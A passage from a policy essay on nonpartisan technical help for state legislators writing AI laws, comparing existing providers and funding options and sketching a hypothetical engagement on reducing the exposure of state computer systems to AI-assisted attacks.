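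A prison engagement could take up to two years before a bill passed. A working group on frontier models might spend that long on a bill that Congress then overrides. States therefore have the least authority over frontier models, the subject on which they also have the least data. A group that studied fraud or the state's own use of AI would run much less risk of having its bill overridden, because even the July bill left those subjects to the states.

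### A supplier that both parties trust

Several nonpartisan organizations already teach state legislators about AI. The most established is the National Conference of State Legislatures, which the legislatures help fund. It tracks bills, publishes research and holds meetings. Jacobson and colleagues used its database to choose their case studies. These services help legislators find out what other states have done, but they are much smaller than a JRI engagement.

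CSG West, the western branch of the Council of State Governments, has offered more intensive training. It and a centre at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) brought nearly 30 legislators to Sacramento for two days of talks by AI researchers, case studies and exercises. In *Shaping the Future of AI*, Patel describes plans for follow-up interviews with some participants, but does not mention a longer analysis of any state's problems, a drafting service, or who paid for the training.

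State officials already know the council from JRI, which is an advantage. But Patel's summary of the workshop recommends that states ban algorithmic discrimination and require audits, which shows how easily training can turn into advice. Those may be good ideas, but discrimination is the subject that split the parties in Colorado and Illinois. A Republican who read the summary might reasonably doubt that the next workshop would be neutral.

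Future Caucus brings together young legislators from both parties, and its AI task force offers briefings, tools and reading lists. Its description of the task force does not mention drafting or a funder. Princeton's State AI Policy Forum, which started after the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew from the multistate group, deliberately avoids model bills.

Legislators who want help with a bill's text can get it more easily from their own side. ALEC provides model bills for conservatives, and members of the Democrats' private chat share and adapt each other's wording. In Georgia, Pew offered a long study of the state's problem and then open help with the bill. None of the nonpartisan groups described here seems to offer that combination.

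Some evidence suggests that legislators would accept such help from academics. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, legislators ranked seven kinds of advisers, and both parties on average put academics and think tanks second for advice on AI's ethical and social effects. Republicans gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, so a provider that refused to hear from industry would lose Republican support.

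Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise on AI, so they might accept a temporary outside team more easily than a permanent office. Utah is an exception. According to Morabito, its Republican legislature voted unanimously to create its AI office, although that office is also meant to help companies.

Money would be harder to find than experts. The federal government paid for much of JRI, but the current administration has cancelled grants to JRI's providers and opposes many state AI laws. AI companies could pay, but the resulting bills might regulate them. If a foundation that gives to AI safety groups paid, opponents would say it had already decided what the answer should be. Axios reports that political groups funded by the industry are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules, so any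 provider should expect hostile attention.

The state could pay for some of the work. Open Philanthropy put the cost of developing a prison reform at no more than about $925,000 per state, which most legislatures could afford. Paying would also show that a state's leaders really wanted the help. But legislators might be reluctant to spend money on a study before they knew it would be useful, and poorer states might be left out.

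### An illustration: AI-enabled attacks on state systems

The engagement described here is hypothetical. No state has asked for it, and all of the state's figures are invented. It concerns attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in government computers. The state has its own records on this risk and clear authority to act on it.

**The request.** The governor, the chief justice and the leaders of both parties in each chamber sign a public letter asking how exposed the state's systems are, how to reduce the exposure and what that would cost. A legislative committee also makes the request in writing, so that technical advice on the bill is less likely to count as lobbying.

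The working group includes legislators from both parties, the state's head of information technology, the budget director, the attorney general, and people who run systems for a county, a school district and a public hospital. The counties need to be included because they would have to carry out much of the law. Arkansas left the state Board of Corrections out of its working group, and the board later undid much of the reform.

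Analysts collect three years of records on security incidents, repairs and recovery costs. They match the records to find out whether attackers got in through a known flaw that nobody had repaired, a stolen password, or an employee who believed a fake message. They work on the state's own computers and publish only totals, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

They look at how quickly the state repairs serious security flaws, which matters more as AI helps attackers find and use them faster. They don't count attacks that used AI, because the records would rarely show it. The number of flaws open at any time can be calculated the same way as a prison population. It is roughly the number discovered each year multiplied by the average time they stay open.

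If agencies find 1,200 serious flaws a year and take an average of 73 days, or a fifth of a year, to repair each one, about 240 will be unrepaired at any time. The table shows what would happen if agencies found more flaws because of AI, with and without a policy that cut the average repair time to 30 days.

| Flaws discovered a year | Open at any time, 73-day repairs | Open at any time, 30-day repairs |
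|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (now) | 240 | 99 |
| 2,400 | 480 | 197 |
| 4,800 | 960 | 395 |

The group doesn't have to agree on how fast AI will improve. It can see that faster repairs would keep the number of open flaws below today's level until discoveries reached about 2,900 a year, nearly two and a half times the present rate. Above that rate, the state would need to do more. The table is somewhat optimistic, because repairs would slow if the same staff had to handle more flaws. The analysts would have to estimate how many repairs the staff could manage before a backlog built up.

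**The options.** The analysts give the group a cost and an estimated effect for each of these:

- a 30-day limit for repairing serious flaws, with reports to the legislature on agencies that miss it
- a shared repair team for counties and school districts that can't afford their own
- money to replace old systems that nobody can repair
- a rule that staff must phone a known number before changing where a payment goes
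- a condition in state contracts that vendors report break-ins within three days

When a legislator proposes exempting small agencies from the limit, the analysts can estimate how many flaws would stay open. Hardly anyone wants the state's computers to be easy to attack, so there should be fewer disputes over values than there were about sentencing in Nebraska. The group would still argue about money and about whether the state should tell counties what to do.

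Before the vote, the group publishes its forecast and the figures it will use to judge the law: average repair time, the number of serious flaws still open, and how long it takes to restore a service from backups in a yearly test. It leaves out the number of successful attacks, because a low count could be luck and better monitoring could raise it.

The state could also run a randomized trial of the shared repair team, which JRI never did. If 60 counties want the team's help and it can serve only 30 in the first year, the state could choose those 30 by lottery and compare their repair times with the rest. A university that had no part in the analysis or the bill would publish the results, whatever they were. If repair times had fallen just as much in the counties still waiting, legislators would know not to pay for the team again.
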